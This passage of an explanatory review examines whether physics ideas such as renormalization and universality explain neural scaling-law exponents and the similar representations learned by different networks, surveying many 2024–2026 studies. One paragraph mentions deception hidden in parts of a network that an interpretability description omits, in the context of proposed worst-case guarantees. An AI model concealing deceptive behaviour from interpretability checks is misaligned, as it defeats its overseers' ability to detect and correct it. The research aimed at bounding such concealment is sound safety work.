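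The corrections can shrink very slowly. In the paper's main numerical example, with *a* = 0.2, the formulas imply that the largest correction to the loss shrinks as $P^{-1/6}$ relative to the leading term, so reducing this ratio by a factor of ten takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

One of their simulations shows, on a small scale, the practical benefit that makes universality attractive. They used the RG to calculate the noise and interaction strength that a system trained on 500 examples would need to behave like one trained on 1,000. The smaller system had larger errors with the original settings, but with the calculated ones its errors matched the larger system's in every mode the two shared. The method relied on strong regularization (a heavy penalty on large weights) and has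 not yet been extended to changes in network width, which matter more in practice.

On the four tests, the theory has a defined scale, a complete RG step, and a way to sort perturbations, though a less sharp one than in physics. Its only fixed point is the trivial one without interactions. Its exponents are not the same for all networks, because they depend on *a*, which comes from the data and the architecture. In the Gaussian limit, for example, one part of the loss falls as $P^{-a/(1+a)}$, so the exponent is 0.17 for *a* = 0.2 and 0.5 for *a* = 1. Peraza Coppola and colleagues compare the spectrum's role to that of the dimension of space in physics. The comparison is fair, but physicists know a magnet's dimension before doing any experiment, whereas *a* has to be measured for each combination of data and architecture.

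The theory also covers only weak departures from the Gaussian limit, and its approximations do not distinguish between errors on the training data and on new data. The paper leaves quantitative comparison with real-world networks to future work.

### Renormalization without universality

Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no precise or agreed notion of "scale" in data or models, and no agreed way to coarse-grain. Kernel modes work well for defining scale in very wide networks, but someone studying a language model could just as well use the length of a stretch of text. The two definitions might not make the same details irrelevant.

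Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, do not expect universality and criticality to hold in neural networks generally. A few relevant parameters are enough to describe a magnet near its critical point, but even a coarse description of a network may need a very large number of features. They also see no fundamental reason why the space of possible networks should contain the right kind of fixed points. They allow that universality may be genuine in special settings, such as the infinite-width limit, where Peraza Coppola and colleagues found it.

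Greenspan and colleagues nevertheless want to use renormalization to interpret networks because of a different property, the separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary within limits without much effect on large-scale behaviour. An interpretability researcher who describes a network in terms of a few thousand features always leaves something out, and with current methods, the researcher can't tell how much harm the omitted part could do. Greenspan and colleagues hope to prove that, for a given coarse description, no change confined to the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. If the behaviour were deception, for example, this bound would limit how much of it could be hidden in the parts of the network that the description leaves out.

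A guarantee like this would need a coarse-graining step and a reliable way to sort perturbations. It would not need two networks to share an exponent, or even a fixed point, so the objections to universality do not count against it. The guarantee is still a research proposal, and Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous versions to hold at first only in toy models and under restricted conditions.

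## Are the exponents of neural scaling laws universal?

A neural scaling law relates a network's loss *L* to a resource *x*, such as model size, training data or compute:

$$L = L_0 + A\,x^{-\alpha}$$

For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall below a floor $L_0$, however large *x* becomes. The loss above this floor is called the reducible loss. If the exponent α is universal, the data, the architecture and the optimizer (the rule for updating weights during training) can affect the coefficient *A* but not α. Improving *A* saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, while improving α saves a larger fraction as models grow.

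Nobody has established that the exponents are universal for language models. One theory derives the exponent from the statistics of the training text, and another derives fixed exponents from the design of the models. Each theory fits some real training runs, and at least one study has found that some changes to architecture shift the exponent slightly.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) described a "variance-limited" regime, in which the exponent is 1 whatever the data or architecture, and a "resolution-limited" regime, in which the exponent depends on the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) later stressed that both kinds of exponent occur together in linear models, with the data-dependent exponent applying to whichever resource is the bottleneck and the exponent of 1 applying to the resources that are already plentiful.

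### Exponents from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text.

One is how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. For tokens *n* places apart, the correlation falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ (this β is not the critical exponent of the same name). In a sample of *P* tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about $P^{-1/2}$. A real correlation stands out only if it is larger than that, so the model can make use of tokens up to a distance of

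$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The other property is the entropy of the next token, meaning the uncertainty that remains about it once the previous *n* tokens are known. This falls towards its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to use everything within reach, its reducible loss is the extra entropy at distance $n^*$:

$$L - L_0 \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. With ten times as much text, the model's reach grows 3.7-fold and its reducible loss falls to 65% of its previous value. For WikiText, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025.

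They then trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on samples of different sizes. On WikiText, the fitted exponent agreed with the prediction even when the fit used all eight points. On TinyStories, it agreed in fits that used up to ten of the first twelve points. The theory also predicts a scaling collapse. A model's loss when it sees only *n* previous tokens gives a different learning curve for each *n*, and these curves fell onto a single curve when the team rescaled the axes using β and γ.

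The prediction has no adjustable parameters, but it depends partly on neural networks. Long token sequences occur too rarely to measure γ directly by counting them, so the team estimated it from the losses of trained models. The estimates agreed across several designs, including one that looks up token sequences instead of training a network, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures might form a universality class, with the same exponent on a given dataset and different coefficients. Within this class, the exponent would depend on the dataset but not on the architecture. They expect shallow networks to fall outside the class because such networks can't learn quickly enough within the available context. Their experiments reached contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts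 of 100,000 or more.

### Exponents from the design of language models

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take the opposite view. They propose that current language models belong to a single class with fixed exponents, and that data and architecture mostly affect the coefficients:

$$L = \frac{c_1}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_2}{m} + \frac{c_3}{\ell} + L_0$$

Here τ is training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate (the size of the update), *m* is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers. Each of the first three terms comes from a different mechanism.

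The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. A network can be nearly certain of one token only if its score is far above the others, so training has to keep enlarging the scores. Call their typical size *s*. When *s* is large, most of the remaining loss comes from inputs on which the top two scores nearly tie, and the share of such inputs shrinks as 1/*s*. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/*s*, and its slope to $1/s^2$. Gradient descent moves at a speed set by the slope:

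$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{s^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \propto \tau^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - L_0 \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this law for a single-layer model that learns to imitate another. The data need not follow a power law, but the result holds only while the learner's scores are large and still much smaller than the target's. If the target probabilities are nearly even, the loss falls roughly exponentially. The team uses "universal" to mean that the exponent is insensitive to other details within this range.

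The width term comes from superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. The features must then overlap, and the average squared overlap between random directions in *m* dimensions is 1/*m*. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that the loss of a small model also fell as 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequency distributions. But when the model represented only the most common features, without overlap, and the frequency of the *k*th feature fell as $k^{-a}$, the exponent was about *a* − 1. With *a* = 1.2, for example, it would be 0.2 instead of 1. Even with strong superposition, the exponent rose above 1 when the frequencies fell steeply enough. Token frequencies in real text have *a* close to 1, which is inside the range where the 1/*m* law held.

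A fit to open language models gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, argues that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism. A better test would be whether measured overlaps predict how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or feature frequencies.

The depth term comes from averaging. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) presents evidence that most layers of a language model make similar small corrections. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the mean squared error as 1/ℓ. The paper notes that other mechanisms could produce the same law, and it does not explain why the layers are so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) proposes an explanation for this similarity.

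The laws for model size and compute follow from these terms. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters *N*, the loss from width and depth is smallest when $m/\ell = c_2/(2c_3)$. Width and depth then grow in proportion, so *N* grows as $m^3$, and both terms fall as $N^{-1/3}$. If the model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens *D*, so the time term falls as $D^{-1/3}$. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. The loss for a given amount of compute *C* is smallest when *N* and *D* grow in proportion, so each grows as $C^{1/2}$ and the reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$.

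### How well the fits separate the two views

Liu and Gore tested their formula on three families of language models. Pythia is a public suite of eight models, the Chinchilla runs were DeepMind's 2022 experiments on balancing model size against data, and Farseer is a more recent set of runs by another group. The table gives the exponents from fits that treated them as free parameters.

| Runs | Resource | Fitted exponent | Predicted |
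|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.333 |
| Chinchilla, original analysis | Data | 0.28 | 0.333 |
| Chinchilla, later refit | Data | 0.37 | 0.333 |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore's fit | Data | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.333 |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore's fit | Width | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 1 |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore's fit | Depth | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.333 |
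| Farseer | Model size | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.333 |

The data exponents are much closer to one third than to the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues' theory gives for their two datasets. But this is weak evidence by the standards of physics, because the two earlier Chinchilla values differ by more than twice the gap between the critical exponents β of one-component and three-component magnets, even though both values come from the same experiments. The Farseer exponent for model size is also about three standard errors below the prediction.

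Liu and Gore's main fits also assume the exponents and adjust only the coefficients, so the fits can't show that other exponents would fit worse. Liu and Gore exclude early or poorly trained points, including 80 of the 404 Farseer runs. Excluding such points is reasonable in principle because the theory covers only late training, but they chose how many to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of a fit that already assumed exponents of one third. The range of sizes is also narrow. For Pythia, they estimated the width coefficient, the depth coefficient and the floor from only six models, and they acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive.

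Exponents are hard to tell apart over a short range of compute. At an exponent of 1/6, a tenfold increase in compute leaves 68% of the reducible loss. Suppose a rival theory predicts an exponent of 0.18. After a millionfold increase, the two theories predict that 10% and 8.3% of the reducible loss will remain, a difference that careful measurement could detect. After a hundredfold increase, they predict 46% and 44%, a relative difference of only about 6%.

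Uncertainty about the floor, $L_0$, can hide a difference of that size. Two of Liu and Gore's fits to the Chinchilla runs give $L_0$ as 1.785 and 1.762. They want to measure the exponent of the reducible loss, which by their formula was about 0.38 at the top of the range, so the two floors also differ by about 6% of that loss.

In their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, the physicists Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) are even more sceptical. They note that exponents can depend on how researchers preprocess the data and on whether the network learns new features, and that the power law itself may be an artefact of fitting too few alternatives.

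Liu and Gore suggest that the two views may describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies. This resembles the magnets whose apparent universality class changes as they approach the critical point, but they leave open what sets the boundary between the two stages in networks.

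The two groups may also be measuring different things. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by the amount of text rather than by size or compute. In Liu and Gore's formula, the model sees every token once, so more text also means more training. An experiment that held the text fixed and varied the number of training steps would help separate these effects.

### Does the optimizer change the exponent?

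Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, report that the scaling exponent depends on the optimizer. They trained only the output weights of networks with a fixed random hidden layer and measured how the loss fell with the number of hidden units. On data with a spectrum meant to resemble that of language, the exponent was 0.12 ± 0.07 for ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 ± 0.02 for natural gradient, a method that rescales updates so that all directions learn at the same speed.

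The comparison is seriously flawed because gradient descent ran for only 2,000 steps, while the natural-gradient result came from solving the equations directly. Both methods minimize the same squared error, so with enough steps gradient descent should reach essentially the same solution. Its lower exponent may therefore show only that larger networks were further from that solution when training stopped. Ramani and Jain caution that the result may not carry over to language models. They cite an experiment in which the advantage of two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, over the standard AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models got larger, whereas a better exponent would have increased it.

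*Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) compared seven optimizers in a single softmax layer. It separated the loss into a radial part, which falls as the scores grow, and a tangential part, which comes from weights pointing in slightly wrong directions. Each part falls as a power of training time, with an exponent that depends on the optimizer. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the radial exponent was 0.35 and the tangential exponent was 0.33. For Adam, a widely used optimizer, they were 0.48 and 0.08, so no single power law described its loss.

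The difference disappeared when the team retuned the learning rate for each amount of data. Write *z* for the learning rate at a fixed batch size, and $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_t$ for the radial and tangential exponents. Their approximate theory gives

$$L \approx a\,(zD)^{-\alpha_r} + b\,z^{2\alpha_r}D^{-\alpha_t}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. Raising the learning rate reduces the radial part and increases the tangential part. At the best setting the two stay in proportion, and the loss falls as $D^{-(2\alpha_r+\alpha_t)/3}$. The theory also requires $2\alpha_r + \alpha_t = 1$, which makes this exponent one third for any optimizer that obeys it. The measured sums were 1.03 for SGD and 1.04 for Adam.

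For six of the seven optimizers, the tuned exponent was within 2.5% of one third. The seventh, SignGD, reached one third only when the team also tuned the batch size. Practical learning-rate schedules lowered the loss by 30 to 60% but barely changed the exponent.

This is good evidence that the optimizer is an irrelevant detail in this model. Lee and colleagues also find that the exponent rises above one third if fewer inputs lie close to the boundary between two answers, so that detail does matter. Separating the details that change the exponent from those that don't is much of what a universality claim needs, although the calculation involves no renormalization step. However, the model has only one layer and relies on weights that can grow without limit. The team did not test weight decay, which restrains that growth in most language models.

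### Does the architecture change the exponent?

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found changes to the transformer that appear to improve its scaling exponent. In the most effective design, the model starts training with fewer layers. Partway through, the researchers copy a block of middle layers and train the copies separately. The design also includes a "boundary operator", which rescales the signal between blocks and adds back the output of an early block.

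A standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the same loss at $10^{18}$ operations, and 1.55 times as much at $10^{20}$. If only the coefficient had improved, this ratio would have stayed constant. With the boundary operator alone, the ratio rose from 1.12 to 1.25. Other changes, such as making the standard transformer deeper for its width, gave an advantage that did not grow with compute.

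A ratio that rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold range implies an exponent only about 4% larger, which would be hard to detect by comparing separately fitted exponents. Chen and colleagues could detect it because they trained both designs on the same data and compared them at equal loss.

They also trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest amount of compute in their fits. Its loss was slightly below the prediction. This supports the fitted law for the growing model, but the estimated 1.8-times advantage at that scale still depends on extrapolating the standard transformer's curve.

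Tuning could distort any comparison of exponents between architectures. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with settings chosen for the standard transformer, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Earlier studies that used the same settings for every architecture could therefore have missed real differences. A badly tuned baseline could also create a false difference, so the team tuned each architecture separately.

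These results weaken the case for Liu and Gore's hypothesis but don't refute it. Liu and Gore expect looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times, to change only the coefficients. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this, since sharing weights between passes carried a roughly constant-factor penalty. But the boundary operator and growth did change the exponent. Liu and Gore could reply that these alter how computation is divided among layers, and that their prediction applies only "if the underlying mechanisms are unchanged". Unless they say in advance which designs alter the mechanisms, they could use this condition to explain away almost any failed prediction.

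### What scaling collapse adds

In physics, members of a universality class share scaling functions as well as exponents. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a similar-looking collapse in training curves. They trained small transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess game records, and simpler networks on an artificial regression task, each for the length that made best use of its compute. The collapse appeared when they divided each model's reducible loss by its final value, and the compute used so far by the total.

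Within each task, curves from models of different sizes fell onto a single curve. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes late in training were smaller than the differences between runs of the same model with different random seeds.

One curve does not serve all datasets and architectures, however. Each combination has its own, and so does each learning-rate schedule. The reason is clearest at a constant learning rate, where the reducible loss is approximately $t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$ for *t* training tokens and *p* parameters, in suitable units. At the best training length, the two terms stay in the ratio ν/μ as models grow. The rescaled curve is then

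$$\ell(x) = \frac{(\nu/\mu)\,x^{-\mu} + 1}{(\nu/\mu) + 1}$$

where *x* is the fraction of training completed. Model size has dropped out, but the exponents have not. If μ and ν are both 1/3, the reducible loss one eighth of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value. If both are 0.185, it is 1.23 times. Both families would collapse perfectly, each onto its own curve.

The collapse therefore shows that one family of models scales consistently, but not that different families share exponents. It is still useful for finding mistakes. In the chess experiment, Qiu and colleagues increased training length too quickly with model size, using an exponent of 1.2 instead of the estimated optimum of 1.02. This made the final losses only slightly worse, but the curves visibly separated.

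## Does shared training data explain why different networks learn similar representations?

Neural networks can encode the same inputs in similar ways without sharing an exponent. Shared training data explains part of this similarity. In controlled experiments on small networks, pairs became more similar when they had more training examples in common, but also when they learned more similar tasks from identical images. Some similarity also appears between networks trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and text, although it is coarser than early reports suggested.

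### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their design, objective or data. A photograph and its caption come from the same events in the world, so a network that models either kind of data well must capture something about those events. As a network learns more tasks, fewer representations will work for all of them, which should push capable networks towards the same one. The name compares training data to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of real objects.

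Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a broad set of tasks had more similar representations than those that performed badly. They also compared vision models with language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations of captions resembled the vision models' representations of the matching images. They acknowledge that different sensors capture different information, which limits convergence. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

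A network represents each input as a list of numbers, the activations in one of its layers. Two networks use different coordinates, and often different numbers of them, so instead of comparing activations directly, researchers compare how the representations of different inputs relate to each other within each network.

One common measure of similarity is the overlap of nearest neighbours. In a collection of captioned images, for example, the three photographs closest to one of a red car might be a blue car, a van and a red barn in a vision model. In a language model given only the captions, the three closest might be the blue car, the van and a racetrack. The models share two neighbours out of three, so the score for this input is 0.67. The overall score is the average over all inputs. With *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, chance gives a score of about *k*/*n*. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours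 and 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, so the chance score was about 0.01.

The other measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of inputs. For each network, take the inner product of the representations of inputs *i* and *j*, which is large when the network treats them as similar. Centre the resulting table so that its rows and columns average zero. If *K* and *L* are the tables for the two networks, then

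$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 if the tables are identical except for an overall scale factor. Unlike neighbour overlap, it depends on how far apart the inputs are as well as on which are closest. If one network stretched large distances more than small ones, every input would keep the same neighbours, but CKA would fall.

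### What could make two networks alike

At least six causes could produce a high score, and several may act together.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The same training examples | Similarity rises with the overlap between training sets, and is low without any overlap |
| The same data distribution | Networks trained on separate samples of one distribution are alike, and changing the distribution makes them differ |
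| The same architecture | Networks of one design are alike even before training |
| The same objective | Changing the task makes networks differ, even if they see identical inputs |
| A bias in the measure | Scores are high even when the inputs are wrongly paired |
| The structure of the world | Similarity extends across datasets and modalities, grows with capability, and eventually reaches fine detail |

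The data distribution and the structure of the world are especially hard to separate, because any collection of real photographs reflects the world.

### Varying the data and the task

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, drew two training sets of equal size from one dataset and varied the proportion of shared examples from zero to 100%. They kept the architecture, task and amount of data the same, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds for image networks and six for small language models. Representational similarity, measured by CKA, rose steadily with overlap in nearly every case, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test data. The few exceptions were among autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images.

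Li and colleagues then held the data fixed and varied the task. Each training image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In the least similar pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In the intermediate pairs, each network learned two attributes, one of which they shared. In the most similar pair, both learned the shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with task overlap even though the images were the same, so shared data cannot be the whole explanation. However, the number of classes also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800, so the tasks became more detailed as well as more similar.

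Li and colleagues compared the causes by calculating the mutual information between overlap and CKA, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both increased together. Mutual information measures how predictable the relationship is rather than how large the effect is. The task figure also comes from a different dataset and a single architecture, so these results don't show that tasks matter more than data.

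Even when the two networks shared no training examples, they learned from the same distribution. The rising trend therefore shows that shared examples increase similarity, but not that they are necessary for it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on disjoint sets of face images still had similar representations.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, worked out what separate samples from one distribution can determine about the codes learned by a linear autoencoder, a very simple network that turns each input into a short code with one matrix and reconstructs the input with another. Stretching the code along one axis leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the second matrix is adjusted to undo the stretch. The data can therefore determine which aspects of the input the code keeps, but not the distances between codes.

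Shi and colleagues trained each autoencoder on its own sample. After plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met their standard for agreement on neighbours or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. So in this model, networks could learn similar representations without sharing examples, but drawing those examples from the same distribution was not enough without weight decay. Larger image networks agreed more readily than the team had predicted. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

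Networks trained on different datasets also provide evidence. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a single learned layer. One network had trained on ImageNet, which is mostly pictures of objects, and the other on Places, a collection of scenes. The combined network still performed well. This counts against shared examples as the only cause, but both datasets consist of photographs taken by people, so they share many statistical properties.

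### Comparisons with untrained networks

If architecture causes the similarity, networks with random weights should already have similar representations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. With training, the average CKA between models fell from 0.864 to 0.612, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. They conclude that architecture accounts for much of the similarity and that training makes the models' representations less similar.

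Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found the opposite with a different measure. They rotated one network's representations to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured how closely the direction of the step from one input to another matched in the two networks. For untrained networks, the average cosine between the two directions was near zero. For trained networks, it was 0.73 between language models, 0.45 between vision models and 0.31 between a vision model and a language model.

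Part of the disagreement probably arises because the measures handle large activations differently. Shang and colleagues first rescaled the representations so that they varied equally in every direction. CKA doesn't include this step, so a few very large activations can dominate it. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, attributes an extreme case to such activations. For one pair of language models, CKA was much lower with training (about 0.01) than without it (about 0.81), while neighbour overlap was higher with training (0.18 to 0.30) than without it (about 0.05).

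This can't fully explain Usama and Chang's result, because their neighbour overlap also fell with training. Part of the reason may be that random weights tend to preserve similarities already present in the input, so two untrained networks could both represent two test problems similarly just because the problems contain the same words. Training also seems to make models' representations less similar mainly in the later layers. In the layers before one could tell from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly, CKA between trained models averaged 0.875, about the same as the untrained figure. In later layers it was 0.274.

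Usama and Chang also tested a consequence of the Platonic hypothesis. If models become alike by representing the world correctly, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Instead, they were more alike on problems that most models failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

By Shang and colleagues' measure, the choice of dataset had little effect on the representations of vision models with the same training objective, although all the datasets contained natural images. The objective mattered more, and models trained to capture the overall content of an image resembled other models more than those trained to fill in missing patches did.

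### Correcting the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two features of the usual method raise similarity scores for larger models. CKA between unrelated representations is well above zero when the networks have many dimensions compared with the number of test inputs, so wider networks score higher. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

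To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that images no longer matched their captions, then recomputed the best score across layers. Repeating this many times gave a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where *s* is the original score. If *s* is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is 0.17.

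Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence of convergence on a global arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

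You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They built a global measure that ignores exact distances by counting the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, this overlap still tended to rise with model size. The scores fell sharply when the lengths of the links also had to agree. At one setting, where a link whose length differed by 10% counted as 0.39 of a full match, the global score dropped to 35% of its original value and the local score to 39%. This suggests that the networks' representations differ mostly in distances, at both scales.

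However, the minimum spanning tree reflects less global structure than it appears to. Shi and colleagues point out that it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration removes the global trend. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the threshold depends largely on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real score. Calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families tested. They conclude that global convergence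 remains an open question.

Their results also give reason to doubt trends in neighbour overlap. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, normalizing the activations differently changed the correlation between neighbour overlap and model size from 0.84 to −0.92. For CKA, the correlation went from 0.70 to −1.00. Some families include only three model sizes, so a few scores can reverse a trend.

### How much detail the networks share

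A test with only 1,024 images can also exaggerate agreement. If the collection contains nothing close to an image of a car, its nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, and two models may share them for lack of alternatives. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbours in a vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model might be captions about the same make of car.

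The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection's size. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that the link between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models levels off in recent models.

Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection tests agreement at a finer scale, so some decline is unsurprising. In their measurements, each doubling of the test set reduced neighbour overlap by about 33% for vision-language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for Pythia language models that started from different random seeds. Overlap due to chance alone would halve. Networks that shared more of their data and design thus agreed in finer detail, as expected if much of their similarity came from common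 causes. But the comparison changes data, architecture and objective together, so it can't isolate the effect of data.

### Inherited similarity and universality

Even complete agreement between two networks would not show universality in the physicists' sense. Xenon and a uniaxial magnet share an exponent because their microscopic differences shrink under the renormalization group. Language models, by contrast, may be alike because they learn from much of the same text. Li and colleagues note that GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

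Vision models and language models still share a common source, because the people who write about the world also take the photographs, and captions describe images. Huh and colleagues' own explanation relies on a common cause, namely that all the representations derive from one reality. The dispute is over whether networks inherit their similarity from the world or only from similar datasets. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that events in the world are not themselves a representation, so networks can't converge on them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on what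 else networks would converge on.

The similarity measures also capture a different kind of agreement from the one in physics. Neighbour overlap depends on whether both networks place the same individual inputs close together, such as a particular car and a particular van, whereas a critical exponent does not describe any particular molecule or spin. The physical counterpart would be two magnets whose corresponding spins pointed the same way, and belonging to the same universality class does not imply that.

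A defender of the physical analogy could reply that magnets and fluids also share features, since both are three-dimensional and their order parameters have the same symmetry, and that their shared exponent is still considered universal. The data distribution could similarly determine a network's universality class, while the architecture, the random seed and the particular training examples would be irrelevant. Some theories of scaling exponents already give data this kind of role.

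For this reply to succeed, a few measurable properties of the data distribution would have to determine the outcome. Pointing out that two networks had the same data would not be enough. Researchers could test this by training networks on two datasets that share no content but have the same values of those properties, such as English text and an artificial language whose words are correlated over the same distances. The networks should then match in some large-scale quantity, such as how the variance of their representations is spread across dimensions. Changing one of the chosen properties should alter that quantity by a predictable amount, while other changes to the data should make no difference.

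The linear autoencoder shows that the available theory is far from explaining why networks trained on different data would learn similar representations. Shi and colleagues identify which details of training affect the distances between codes. But the information a code keeps depends on the correlations between all the input variables, so the similarity between two such autoencoders comes from their data, and datasets with different content will generally produce different codes.
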